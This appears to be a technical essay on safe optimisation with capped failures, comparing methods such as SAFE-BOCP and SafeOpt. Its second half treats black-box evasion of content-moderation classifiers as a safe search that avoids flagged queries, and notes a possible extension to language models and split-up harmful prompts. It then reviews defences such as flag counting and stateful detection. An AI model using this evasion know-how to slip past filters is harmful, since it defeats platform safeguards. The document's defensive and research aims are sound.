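Suppose α = 0.25, T = 36, η = 0.5 and e₁ = 0.5. The cap allows nine unsafe queries, and a is (9 − 1 − 1)/35 = 0.2. Each safe query lowers the excess by 0.1, and each unsafe one raises it by 0.4. The fourth column below shows the lower bound for a setting with a predicted slack of 6 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5, assuming the model's prediction there does not change.

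| Query | Excess before it | β | Lower bound at that setting | Result of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.6 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 3.4 | Unsafe |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.28 | −0.4 | Unsafe |
| 4 | 1.2 | Infinite | None | Safe (seed) |
| 5 | 1.1 | Infinite | None | Safe (seed) |
| 6 | 1.0 | Infinite | None | Safe (seed) |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.64 | −2.2 | Safe |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | −0.4 | Safe |
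| 9 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.8 | |

The search could have tried the setting at either of the first two queries. It had to avoid the setting from the third query through the eighth, and may try it at the ninth.

### Why the cap holds for any slack function

The proof only requires counting unsafe queries. An unsafe query can occur only while the excess is below 1, and it adds 0.4, so the excess stays below 1.4. If N of the 36 queries are unsafe, the final excess is 0.5 + 0.4N − 0.1(36 − N), or 0.5N − 3.1. This must be below 1.4, so N must be below 9.

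This argument does not use the Gaussian process, so the slack may be discontinuous, the kernel may be wrong, and the argument requires no known norm or Lipschitz constant. A bad model leads to more failures at first and then to more queries at the seed, but the cap still holds. The theorems cover only safety, so a search with a poor model may satisfy them and still end with a poor setting.

The proof still assumes that the seed is safe every time the search returns to it and that the user fixes T in advance. It also requires that a is not negative, so αT must be at least 1 + (1 − e₁)/η. The cap must therefore allow more than one failure, although the minimum is close to one when η is large or the initial excess is close to 1.

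The deterministic version of SAFE-BOCP requires exact readings of the slack and guarantees N/T ≤ α with certainty. The probabilistic version allows noisy readings and counts a query as unsafe whenever its reading falls below a positive threshold ω. It sets ω so that the noise in each reading exceeds ω with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore counts every unsafe query and keeps N/T ≤ α.

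For 25 queries and δ = 0.1, the permitted probability is 0.42% per query. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, ω is about 2.6 centimetres, and the program counts many harmless queries as failures. If the seed's slack is less than 2.6 centimetres, the program can count even a query at the seed as a failure, which can keep the search there.

The user has to know how often the noise produces large errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating this from recorded noise samples and adding a correction for the sampling error. In this example, the correction alone must be below 0.42%, which takes about 130,000 samples at 99% confidence. This assumption about noise is weaker than SafeOpt's assumptions about the slack, but an engineer may still find it hard to check.

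### SAFE-BOCP against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two methods on a problem with one parameter and exact slack readings, averaging over 1,000 searches. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a correct norm bound, it made no unsafe queries, and its final setting after 20 queries still reached about 83% of the best safe score. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed to make up to 10% of its queries unsafe, did only slightly better, at 84.5%.

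The researchers then gave both methods a kernel three times too wide, so the model assumed a much smoother function than the real one. In searches of 50 queries, more than 30% of SafeOpt's queries had been unsafe by the 25th, when its score levelled off at 94.5% of the best. SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe queries within its 30% cap throughout and had reached 97.5% by the 20th query.

With noisy readings and the right kernel, both methods met their safety targets and their scores differed by at most five percentage points. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large, because more noise widens its confidence bounds.

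Two tests on more realistic problems had similar results. In the first, the methods recommended films to ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each cap. In the second, a simulated chemical reactor, the methods varied temperature and acidity to increase the yield. SafeOpt again met its target only at high noise levels. Nobody knows the true norm in either test, so the researchers set SafeOpt's norm bound to 3, a value from earlier work.

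These results are good evidence that the cap holds when the model is wrong. They are less useful for ranking the two methods by score, because SafeOpt is designed to avoid all failures, while SAFE-BOCP is designed to use the failures it is allowed.

### Comparisons with a treatment nobody gave

Avery and colleagues extend SAFE-BOCP to problems where the slack itself is partly unobservable. A doctor who gives a patient a new drug sees its effect but not what the standard drug would have done. The program estimates that missing outcome from earlier patients and adds a margin large enough to cover the true value with probability 1 − ε. To allow for the remaining errors, it lowers the cap to

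α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the new cap is about 4%. If the constraint contains four such estimates, each with ε = 0.01, the errors add up and the cap falls to about 1%. Patients in the earlier data may also differ from new patients, so the program gives more weight to data that resemble the new group. The guarantee depends on getting those weights right, which brings back an assumption that SAFE-BOCP avoided.

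In tests on a reaction simulator and film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate. Few of the violations the program counted were real, because the margins were cautious. When the margins are large or the tolerance is small, the method may keep returning to the standard treatment and learn little.

### A capped rate or an uncertain zero

The argument for a cap is that it accurately describes how the search will behave. SafeOpt's guarantee of no failures depends on a norm bound, and the 2024 audit found that nobody has managed to derive that bound from engineering knowledge. If a user wrongly trusts the guarantee, the violation rate can exceed 30%, as it did in the test with the wide kernel. Setting a cap of 10% keeps the rate at or below that level, provided the search is long enough for the proof to apply.

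However, the cap relies on the system surviving its failures. SAFE-BOCP returns to the seed after an unsafe query, which is impossible if the query has destroyed the only robot or killed the patient. A very low cap does not help, because at α = 0.001 a search of 100 queries is allowed no unsafe queries, and the proof no longer applies. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

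If a single failure would be final, a safety guarantee with uncertain constants is still more useful than a cap on unsafe queries, because it offers some protection against the first failure. The alternative is to search only in a simulator or not to search at all. If the system can survive failures, the cap is the better choice unless the constants are well established.

A program could also combine the two approaches by using, at each query, the larger of SafeOpt's proven β and SAFE-BOCP's β. A larger β never certifies additional settings, so SafeOpt's proof still applies if its constants are right. If they are wrong, the cap still holds because the search returns to the seed when the excess reaches 1. The main drawback is that the search is at least as cautious as SafeOpt and may never leave the seed, as happened in nearly a third of the audit's searches with the true norm.

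### When a crash returns only a label

On many machines, a trial either finishes or crashes, and nobody can measure how close a finished trial came to crashing, just as an egg that survives a fall doesn't show how close it came to breaking.

This makes certification much harder. In the first cart-pole example, a measured slack of 5 centimetres certified another half unit. The label "safe" means only that the slack is at least 0, which certifies no distance. With labels alone, a Lipschitz constant cannot extend the safe set beyond the settings already tried, so the search must either make some other assumption or be allowed some unsafe queries. SAFE-BOCP can count failures from labels alone, but its Gaussian process learns from measured slacks, so users would have to replace that part.

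In *Efficient tuning of an isotope separation online system through safe bayesian optimization*, Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues (2024) point out that SafeOpt's guarantees do not apply to a function that jumps between "safe" and "unsafe". They use a simulation to turn these labels into a function that changes more gradually, which a Gaussian process can learn. On a computer model of an isotope separator, this led to considerably fewer violations than learning from the labels directly. The benefit depends on how accurate the simulation is.

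Violation avoidance, which Kaji and colleagues introduced in 2009, is simpler. Before trying a new setting, the program finds the nearest setting it has already tried. If that one was unsafe, it discards the new setting and generates another. Suppose the cart was safe at a weight of −6 and crashed at −8. The program accepts −6.9 and rejects −7.1, because the estimated boundary is −7, halfway between the two tried weights. If the real boundary is −6.5, the trial at −6.9 crashes and the estimate moves to −6.45. Until the first crash, every neighbour is safe, so the rule accepts every setting and cannot prevent that crash.

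Classifiers estimate a probability of safety instead. The survey by Kim and colleagues describes two methods for avoiding crashes in computationally intensive simulations. EGO-LS-SVM trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the safe and unsafe labels. EFI GPC sign uses a Gaussian process for the labels and multiplies the probability of safety by the expected improvement in the score. A setting with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of being safe gets a value of 3, and one with an improvement of 4 and a 90% chance gets 3.6, so the search chooses the second. If the first setting's expected improvement were 20, its value would be 6 and the search would choose it despite the 70% risk of a crash.

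A third method in the survey, safe active learning, also limits the expected number of failures. Besides labels, it requires a measurement of risk from safe trials near the boundary, such as a temperature approaching its limit.

After a crash, the program must also enter a score for the crashed setting into its model. Stenger and colleagues describe how it can enter a pessimistic prediction from the model instead of the same bad score for every crash. For example, if the model predicts a score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the program might enter 30, which is two standard deviations lower. This steers the search away from the setting without a sudden drop to zero, and it works with most existing methods because it changes only the data.

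*SLO-Guard* (2026) applies crash-aware tuning to the software that runs language models for users. It first looks for workable configurations with a method similar to simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, and then passes the results to a standard optimiser. The paper argues that when trials are few and failures common, fitting a model of all the settings can take too long compared with running a trial.

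### Evolutionary algorithms under safety constraints

Kaji and colleagues designed violation avoidance for evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of settings, combine pairs of good ones, make random changes and retain the best results. In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) were the first to compare such methods with SafeOpt and its relatives. They tested an evolutionary algorithm with violation avoidance, the same algorithm without any safety rule, and SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, each with and without a Lipschitz constant. Each search started from two or ten safe seeds and had 100 queries, and they ran each test 20 times.

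The first test function had a single peak, and only the top 5% of settings were safe. Violation avoidance performed much like the algorithm without a safety rule. Both evolutionary algorithms, whose populations grew with the number of seeds, made more unsafe queries with ten seeds than with two. Most of the Gaussian process methods made fewer with ten, because they had more data for their models. The versions without a Lipschitz constant found better settings than the originals but made more unsafe queries.

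The second function had four peaks, one in each quarter of the grid. When every seed was near the most isolated of the lower peaks, no method reached the highest one. When the seeds were split evenly between areas near two other peaks, both evolutionary algorithms could reach the highest peak even when unsafe settings surrounded it, because they did not have to certify that each query was safe before making it.

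The layout of the test probably explains part of this success. The two groups of seeds were in the top left and bottom right, and the highest peak was in the bottom left. The algorithm combines two settings by taking each parameter from one or the other, so it can get near the highest peak by taking the horizontal position of a top-left seed and the vertical position of a bottom-right seed. Few real machines are likely to have their seeds and best setting arranged this way.

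SafeOpt and Safe-UCB hardly improved on their seeds in this test. Kim and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant to the steepest slope anywhere on the grid, and the function is very steep at the edges. At one corner the slope is about 244 per unit, so a slack of 10 would certify only settings within 0.04 units, about two grid steps.

The ranking changed when a single unsafe query ended the search. On the four-peak function, violation avoidance usually failed early and finished with poor settings, while the versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB without a Lipschitz constant performed best. On the single-peak function, only the original versions of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made good progress. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe in general but could become safer with checks like violation avoidance. They tested only two artificial functions with two parameters each, so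 their results are weak evidence about larger problems.

### Reporting crashes while tuning robots

A crash report can also help when a person judges the trials without a numerical score. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) present CrashPBO in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*. A user watches two trials, says which was better and reports any crash. The program then records every crashed trial as worse than every successful one. Five crashes and 15 successes produce 75 such comparisons, which lower the model's predictions around the crashed settings.

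In tests on artificial functions, about half of all settings crashed. The table shows the average share of trials that did so.

| How the program chose pairs | Without crash reports | CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|
| New setting against the best so far | 30% | 11% |
| New setting against the previous one | 34% | 17% |
| Two new settings | 18% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure, a 63% reduction in crashes, comes from the first row. The reduction is about 39% compared with the safest version without crash reports, which had a crash rate of 18%. CrashPBO also found slightly better settings on average.

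SafeOpt had few crashes when its kernel was right, but its final settings were no better than those from random search. On standard test functions, where its kernel was a guess, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, which has no safety guarantee. SafeOpt's more conservative search therefore brought little practical benefit in this comparison.

Menn and colleagues then tuned three real robots. On a Furuta pendulum, 4 of CrashPBO's 20 trials failed to swing the pendulum up, compared with 8 without crash reports and 9 with random search. With a small weight attached, the failures numbered 6, 8 and 12. Each method ran only once in each condition, so chance may explain some of the differences.

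On a small quadcopter, three people each used 15 trials to tune a backflip to their own taste, with two or three crashes each. A trial with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a successful one. The third robot, a self-balancing unicycle, had four reported crashes in 20 trials on one task and three in 20 on another. Users may report any unwanted behaviour as a crash, and some of these reports were of behaviour they merely disliked strongly, such as turning too slowly. The method's definition of a crash includes only events from which the system can recover.

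## What carries over to attacks that must avoid flagged queries

In the examples so far, unsafe queries have damaged machines, harmed patients or annoyed users. Content filters create a similar search problem for people who try to get past them. A platform runs every uploaded image through a classifier, which labels it allowed or forbidden. Someone who wants to post a forbidden image can alter it and try again until a version passes. Submitting a version that passes has almost no downside, but one that the classifier flags may lead the platform to restrict or close the account.

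In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that earlier research on black-box evasion attacks was wrong to count all queries equally, whether or not the classifier flagged them. They also remark that if a classifier returns its confidence as a number, avoiding flagged queries is similar to "safe black-box optimization" in reinforcement learning. They cite the 2020 barrier method by Usmanova and colleagues, the predecessor of LB-SGD, but do not develop the comparison, so the assumption-by-assumption comparison below is not theirs.

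### What a flagged query costs

A query counts as flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class, whatever the image really shows. A puppy photo that the classifier wrongly rejects is a flagged query, and a forbidden image that gets through is not. With T for the number of queries and N for the number of flagged ones, Debenedetti and colleagues define the cost of an attack as

cost = c₀T + λN,

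where c₀ is the base cost of any query and λ is the extra penalty for a flagged one. This is the price per unsafe query from the list of formulations, with a charge for ordinary queries added.

Two invented searches show how the penalty affects which one is cheaper. Both reach the same result, and the base cost is 1.

| | Queries | Flagged | Cost if λ = 10 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
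| Search A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Search B | 200,000 | 200 | 202,000 | 400,000 |

Search B becomes the cheaper one once the penalty exceeds about 250.

When Debenedetti and colleagues ran earlier attacks on a standard image classifier, it flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. They then modified several of the attacks, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the modified attacks needed only two or three times as many unflagged queries as before, but others needed hundreds of times as many. The egg-dropping puzzle has the same trade-off, since breaking fewer eggs can require more drops.

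Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the real penalty for a flagged query, which platforms do not publish. Debenedetti and colleagues make what they call an educated guess, based on the public rules of Facebook and Twitter, that one flagged query penalises an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. At that ratio, they consider the total penalty clearly lower for some of their modified attacks than for the originals, and other modified attacks probably impractical against a deployed system.

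Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the 2023 attacks give unflagged queries no weight. A search that minimises only flagged queries can make so many unflagged ones that together they outweigh the flagged ones. Their method takes as input the weight of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one, and minimises the weighted total. When the two weights are equal, it behaves like an ordinary search, and it becomes more cautious as the relative weight of flagged queries rises. When a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the weighted total for locating the classifier's boundary along a given path was about 2.5 times lower than with repeated halving.

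The gains were small when a flagged query cost two or five times as much as an unflagged one, and much larger when it cost at least 100 times as much. According to the later conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, the method reduced the size of the change to the image by up to 40% in some settings. Salmani and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds a parameter to tune and assumes that the boundary is nearly flat at close range, which may not hold for every model.

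### The attack written as a safe search

The attacker's problem fits the notation used for the cart-pole:

| | Tuning the cart-pole | Probing a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | Controller weight | Image |
| Score, f(x) | Tracking performance | Closeness to the forbidden original |
| Slack, s(x) | Distance from the end of the rail, minus the margin | Distance of the classifier's confidence from the flagging threshold |
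| Unsafe query | The cart enters the margin | The classifier flags the image |
| Safe seed | A weight known to work | A harmless image |

The attacker's problem is easier in one respect. An engineer has to run the cart to learn a setting's score, but an attacker can compute how close two images are without submitting either, so only the slack is unknown.

Finding a safe seed is also easy, because almost any ordinary photograph will pass. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that attacks relying on confidence scores typically start from the forbidden original instead and make small changes to it, so they issue only flagged queries. A safe optimiser would never start from an unsafe point. A safe seed helps an attacker less than it helps an engineer, though. An engineer's mediocre controller setting may be close to a good one, but a random harmless photograph looks nothing like the image the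 attacker wants to post.

### Labels instead of measured slack

SafeOpt and LB-SGD both need to measure the slack, or how far a query is from breaking the safety constraint. A filter that returns only "allowed" or "forbidden" does not provide this. Debenedetti and colleagues' comparison with safe optimisation applies to classifiers that return confidence scores, but they doubt that any security-critical classifier would do so, so there may be hardly any such systems.

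*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates what a search loses when it receives only safe or unsafe labels. In its example, safety changes linearly with a single state variable, and the data form one cluster of safe states and one of unsafe states. A line fitted to numerical safety readings, even noisy ones, locates the boundary to within a narrow band. If the search has only labels, the boundary could be anywhere between the two clusters, even when every label is correct.

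Their method, SABRE, nevertheless guarantees that the agent never takes an unsafe action during training. It starts with a policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that must include the true one. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every candidate rule that fits the labels collected so far. To rule out candidates, the agent visits states where they disagree, and between runs it asks a labeller which actions would have been safe there. For a cleaning robot, the labeller could be the owner, who looks at a recorded image of a staircase and says that driving forward would have been unsafe.

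Asking the owner about the staircase does no harm, because the robot does not have to drive down it to get the answer. An attacker can get labels only from the filter, and submitting a forbidden image to it is itself the flagged query the attacker must avoid. An attacker also has no set of simple rules that is sure to include a neural network's decision rule. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) describes another method that guarantees safety from labels alone, but it too trains an agent whose actions need to be safe, and its reward could still be improved.

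### Smoothness that nobody can verify

Even if a filter returned its scores, certifying a new image would require a limit on how fast those scores can change. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the smallest such limit, the network's Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time. The paper also gives ways to compute upper bounds on the constant, but these are extremely large for standard image classifiers.

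In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed upper and lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input. Their upper bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so it grows exponentially with depth. Their lower bound is the steepest slope they found at actual images. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Even before training, the upper bound was about 10²⁷.

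A much smaller constant would also prevent certification. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the filter flags anything above 0.5, so the slack is at most 0.5. Digital images store each colour value in steps of 1/255. If the Lipschitz constant is 128, the search can certify only images within 0.5/128 of an image with the maximum slack. That distance is slightly less than one step in one colour value of one pixel, so the safe set contains only the seed.

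Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. They checked this on a small network with two inputs, where they could sample the whole input space densely. The lower bound was about 136, the dense estimate 144 and the upper bound 389. But a safety proof requires an upper bound. The network's output also changed fastest near the boundary between classes, which is the situation in which the low Lipschitz constant failed in the cart-pole example.

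LB-SGD needs the smoothness constant M, which many networks do not have because their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at corners where the slope changes abruptly. An attacker also cannot see the network's weights, and so cannot compute even the poor bounds that its owner could.

### More than 150,000 inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and Bayesian methods usually handle about 15. The upper bound on the queries LB-SGD needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ for this image. In the 2020 paper that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, the bound grows with the cube, which is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. Neither figure includes the factor for the accuracy ε. With ε = 0.1, LB-SGD's bound for non-convex problems is about 2 × 10¹⁷ queries, ignoring constants. Making that many queries at a thousand per second would take about seven million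 years.

Some of these queries are unavoidable when measurements are noisy. Usmanova and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Shamir showing that black-box search on noisy convex problems can require on the order of d²/ε² queries, even if the constraints are known. That result does not apply directly to a classifier, which normally returns the same output for the same image. Without noise, a search could measure the slope once along every input with 150,529 queries, but that is still far more than an account could make unnoticed.

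A large number of inputs rules out the theorem's guarantee, but it does not protect a filter, because an attack can succeed without that guarantee. The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries per image, and later ones cut that by one to three orders of magnitude. They need so few because they do not look for the best possible image or prove anything about the path to it.

Salmani and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to language models, but they expect difficulties because prompts are discrete. A word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so the idea of a slope does not carry over directly.

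### An optimum on the boundary

Salmani and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the unflagged image closest to the forbidden original. If the classifier's score changes continuously, that image must lie on the classifier's decision boundary, because the attacker could move any other unflagged image slightly closer to the original without it being flagged.

In safe optimisation, the best setting can lie on the boundary, but SafeOpt and LB-SGD both stop short of it. An engineer can usually accept this, since a controller that stays 2 centimetres clear of the margin may be nearly as good as the best one and is more robust. For an attacker, the only benefit of stopping short is protection against small changes to the filter.

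The difference matters less if the attacker needs only a good enough image. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attack as successful once the change is below a set size, and an image within that limit may still be some distance from the classifier's boundary. But the attacker cannot tell how far from labels alone, because locating the boundary requires a pair of nearby images, one that passes and one that the classifier flags.

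### A constraint that reacts to the search

The end of the cart's rail stays fixed, but some safe searches allow the constraint to move. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt whose model treats time as another variable, so that older measurements can count for less. It follows a changing safe region without having to detect when the region changes. TVSafeOpt kept to the safety constraints in a realistic case study with gas compressors, and it did better than SafeOpt on synthetic data. The guarantee that it finds good settings applies only once the problem stops changing.

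A defender may respond to the search itself by retraining the classifier on the attacker's queries, lowering the flagging threshold for a suspicious account or closing the account. A compressor, by contrast, does not change because someone is searching for its best setting. The defender's changes are also abrupt, so under a model designed for gradual drift, an earlier query would still count as evidence of safety after the defender had made it unsafe.

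The defender can also make the replies less informative. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) suggest in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a service could ban an attacker after a random number of further queries, which hides the moment of detection. An engineer may have to deal with a noisy sensor, but not with one that someone has deliberately delayed.

### Ideas that transfer without their guarantees

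The most useful idea to carry over is to count harmful trials separately from harmless ones and decide how many extra harmless trials to accept to avoid one failure. Safe optimisation does this, starting from an input known to be harmless. The 2023 and 2025 attack studies do much the same with flagged and unflagged queries. A platform that closes an account after a certain number of flags in effect sets a limit on failures, which the attacker can reset only by opening another account.

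The guarantees of SafeOpt and LB-SGD do not carry over to these attacks, because they require a numerical measure of how far each query is from being unsafe and a reliable limit on how that margin changes. GoSafeOpt's guarantee also fails, because it depends on interrupting a trial before it becomes unsafe, and an attacker cannot withdraw an image between submitting it and receiving the label.

SAFE-BOCP comes closest to working, because its proof relies only on counting failures and a harmless image can serve as the seed. But capping the share of flagged queries is of little use against a platform that acts on the number of them, since harmless uploads lower the share but not the number. The proof no longer holds once the platform closes the account, because the search cannot return to its seed.

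None of the attacks in the literature had a safety guarantee, and many still succeeded, so the lack of one should not reassure defenders much. The comparison with safe optimisation is more useful for showing which kinds of information and which penalties make an attack harder.

### Measuring robustness in flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues propose measuring defences by the number of flagged queries an attacker makes before succeeding. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure in 2019, counting how often their system detected an attack before it succeeded. Their scheme closes an account after each detection, so the count is also the number of accounts an attacker has to create.

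Ranking filters by the total number of queries needed to evade them can be misleading. Suppose evading one filter takes 5,000 queries, of which 50 are flagged, while evading another takes 1,000, of which 700 are flagged. The first looks five times as strong by total queries, but the second is much harder to defeat if the platform closes accounts after a few flags. Since the penalty for flagged queries varies between platforms, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both numbers so that anyone can calculate the total penalty for their own case.

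The measure has three weaknesses:

- **It depends on the attacks used in the test.** The 2025 methods needed fewer flagged queries than a leading 2023 one, even when Salmani and colleagues counted nothing else. A filter tested only against the older attack would have looked stronger than it was.
- **It misses attacks that make no queries.** Some attackers prepare an image on a model of their own and hope that it also fools the target. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this has a limited success rate but produces no flagged queries while the attacker prepares the image. Such attacks need a separate test.
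- **A filter can score well by flagging too much.** One that rejected every image would never be defeated and would be useless.

The measurement does not affect honest users, but the third weakness can, because a company may try to raise the number by rejecting more harmless images. A published result should therefore include the share of harmless images that the filter flags.

### Withholding scores

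The comparison above supports returning only a label, since a search can infer far less from labels than from scores. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for services that return labels, and they report some evidence that services that return scores may be harder to defend.

A model that returns only labels can still be attacked. All the attacks in the 2023 and 2025 studies used only labels, and many needed no more than a few thousand queries per image. Hiding scores takes away an advantage from the attacker, but it should be only one of several defences.

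It also makes the service less useful to honest people. A photographer whose picture the filter rejects cannot see whether it was borderline or a clear mistake, which makes an appeal harder to argue. Companies that buy a classifier may need scores to choose a threshold that suits their users, since a children's game and a medical forum have different standards. A service can compromise by returning coarse grades. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested returns one of five, from very unlikely to very likely. A service can also show exact scores only to trusted customers and to the staff who review appeals.

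### Counting flags per account

If a platform only blocks each forbidden image, a flagged query is little worse for the attacker than any other. The penalty λ becomes large only when the platform keeps a record of earlier flags. Meta's published penalties, for example, start with short restrictions and can end with the closure of the account. The case for such rules rests on these policies and the cost formula, because neither attack study measured what happened to accounts on a live platform.

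The number of flags is a better basis for penalties than their share of all uploads, because someone with ten flags can reduce that share to about 1% by uploading a thousand harmless photographs. Closing an account achieves little if it is easy to replace. Chen and colleagues assume that opening each new account takes some money or effort, such as paying a fee or linking a valid phone number or credit card.

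Honest users get flagged too. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000, and a user uploads 1,000 harmless images. If the errors are independent, the user has an 8% chance of reaching three flags and a 0.4% chance of reaching five. Among a million such users, a limit of three flags would wrongly penalise about 80,000, and a limit of five about 3,700.

Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. A nurse who posts photographs of wounds may be wrongly flagged again and again for the same reason, while most people never are. Letting flags expire protects people who upload a lot, and removing them after a successful appeal protects people like the nurse. Expiry also lets a patient attacker make more flagged queries, so the platform has to choose a period that balances protecting honest users against limiting attackers. Requiring a phone number or credit card also excludes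 some honest people, including those with good reasons to remain anonymous.

### Examining query histories

Counting flags ignores the queries that pass, but these can also reveal an attack, because an attacker who refines one image submits many similar versions of it. Chen and colleagues built a detector that stores each user's recent queries and compares every new image with them. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking images have similar lists. The detector reports an attack if the average distance between a new image's list and the closest stored lists is too small. Chen and colleagues found that it easily detected the leading attacks of the time and remained effective against attackers who knew about it.

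Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, cite even stronger results for later systems. Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to zero. Another system, which protects models against copying, could force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model.

The same paper proves that better detection has a price. Let H(x) be the list of numbers that represents image x, and let τ be the distance below which two images count as suspiciously similar. The detector catches an attacker who changes x into x′ if

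‖H(x) − H(x′)‖ ≤ τ,

and it raises a false alarm if two unrelated honest images satisfy the same condition. Raising τ makes both events more likely. Hooda and colleagues derive an upper limit on the detection rate for each false-alarm rate, and this limit falls as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. They then tested Blacklight and a similar system on two large image collections. For a given system and type of attack, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms.

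Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. If alarms were independent and each one closed an account, an honest user who uploaded 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing their account. The real figure could be higher, because they calculated the rate on randomly ordered images from a research collection, while people often upload several similar photographs of the same subject.

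*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) confirms that relying on similarity alone leads to false accusations. In its tests, Blacklight flagged every sequence of very similar but harmless images, and tuning it to accept them made it miss more attacks. The paper's own detector adds a second phase that filters out harmless look-alikes, and it raised no false alarms. But the tests used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each type of traffic, so the true false-alarm rate for any one harmless type could still be about 3%, which would be far too high for automatic bans.

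Using more than one sign of an attack also helped in malware detection. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers evaded detectors that kept no query history more than 70% of the time on average. Earlier history-based defences left the evasion rate above 60% in most cases. With MalProtect, which uses more than similarity to detect attacks, the rate peaked at about 18%.

An attacker may spread a harmful purpose over several requests to a language model, each of which looks harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise harmful users from their earlier prompts. Detection improved when the classifier saw up to 30 prompts selected from the user's history, which took only one additional model call. But as the proportion of harmless prompts rose, a larger share of the alarms were false.

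The same thing happens when most accounts are honest. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. Human review or a temporary slowdown is a more reasonable response to a flag than closing the account.

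Keeping histories also means storing what people upload, including images that the filter allowed. Chen and colleagues note that this takes up storage and puts privacy at risk, so their detector keeps the short numerical lists instead of the images and deletes those lists after a limited period. A shorter period protects privacy better but makes it harder to detect an attacker who spreads queries over a longer time.
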